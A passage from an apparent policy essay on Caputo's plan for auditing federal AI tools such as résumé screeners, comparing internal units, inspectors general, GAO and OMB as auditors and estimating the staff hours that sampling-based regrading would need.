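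He acknowledges that although courts can confirm that an agency produced its documents and followed the stated procedure, they cannot tell whether the documents are accurate or the procedure is any good. The hypothetical agency could file twelve monthly reports, each showing that a second reader agreed with 97% of its decisions. If the second reader saw the AI's answer every time, the reports would be genuine but would provide almost no evidence that oversight works.

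Caputo therefore wants several kinds of auditor working together, each of which would bring something different to the résumé tool.

| Auditor | What it could do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A unit inside the agency | Plant errors and reread files every month | May lack independence or share the program office's blind spots |
| The agency's inspector general | Repeat the unit's tests without relying on its word | Needs more technical staff |
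| GAO | Compare agencies and report to Congress | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| A central office, perhaps in OMB | Apply one test to the riskiest tools across government | OMB also pushes agencies to adopt AI faster |

The internal unit should do most of the testing, because only someone with regular access can run tests every month. The inspector general could then regrade 60 of the unit's files without seeing its grades. If the two sets of grades agreed, outsiders would have some reason to trust the unit's other grades. Repeating the grading addresses Caputo's worry about documents better than adding more documents would. M-25-21's independent reviewer would not replace this check, because that reviewer reads the impact assessment and does not have to retest anything.

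Under Caputo's plan, agencies would invest in audits to win in court. That incentive is weaker for hiring than for benefits or regulation, because an applicant who loses a job to a misread résumé can rarely take the agency to court. Congress or OMB would have to require audits of hiring systems directly.

His proposal could also become just more paperwork. For it to succeed, he says, the cost of oversight has to grow more slowly than the complexity of what agencies do. Sampling nearly meets this condition, because rereading 600 files takes 120 hours whether the agency receives 200,000 applications or two million. The hours do increase with the number of separate tools and with each update important enough to require a new test.

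One such sample for each of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory would take about 53,400 hours, or a year's work for some 30 people. This estimate is rough because many of those uses are not in service and a radiologist's time costs more than a personnel specialist's. The government could afford the work. A larger problem is that a program limited to uses labeled high-impact would miss most résumé screening, because OPM generally considers it not high-impact.
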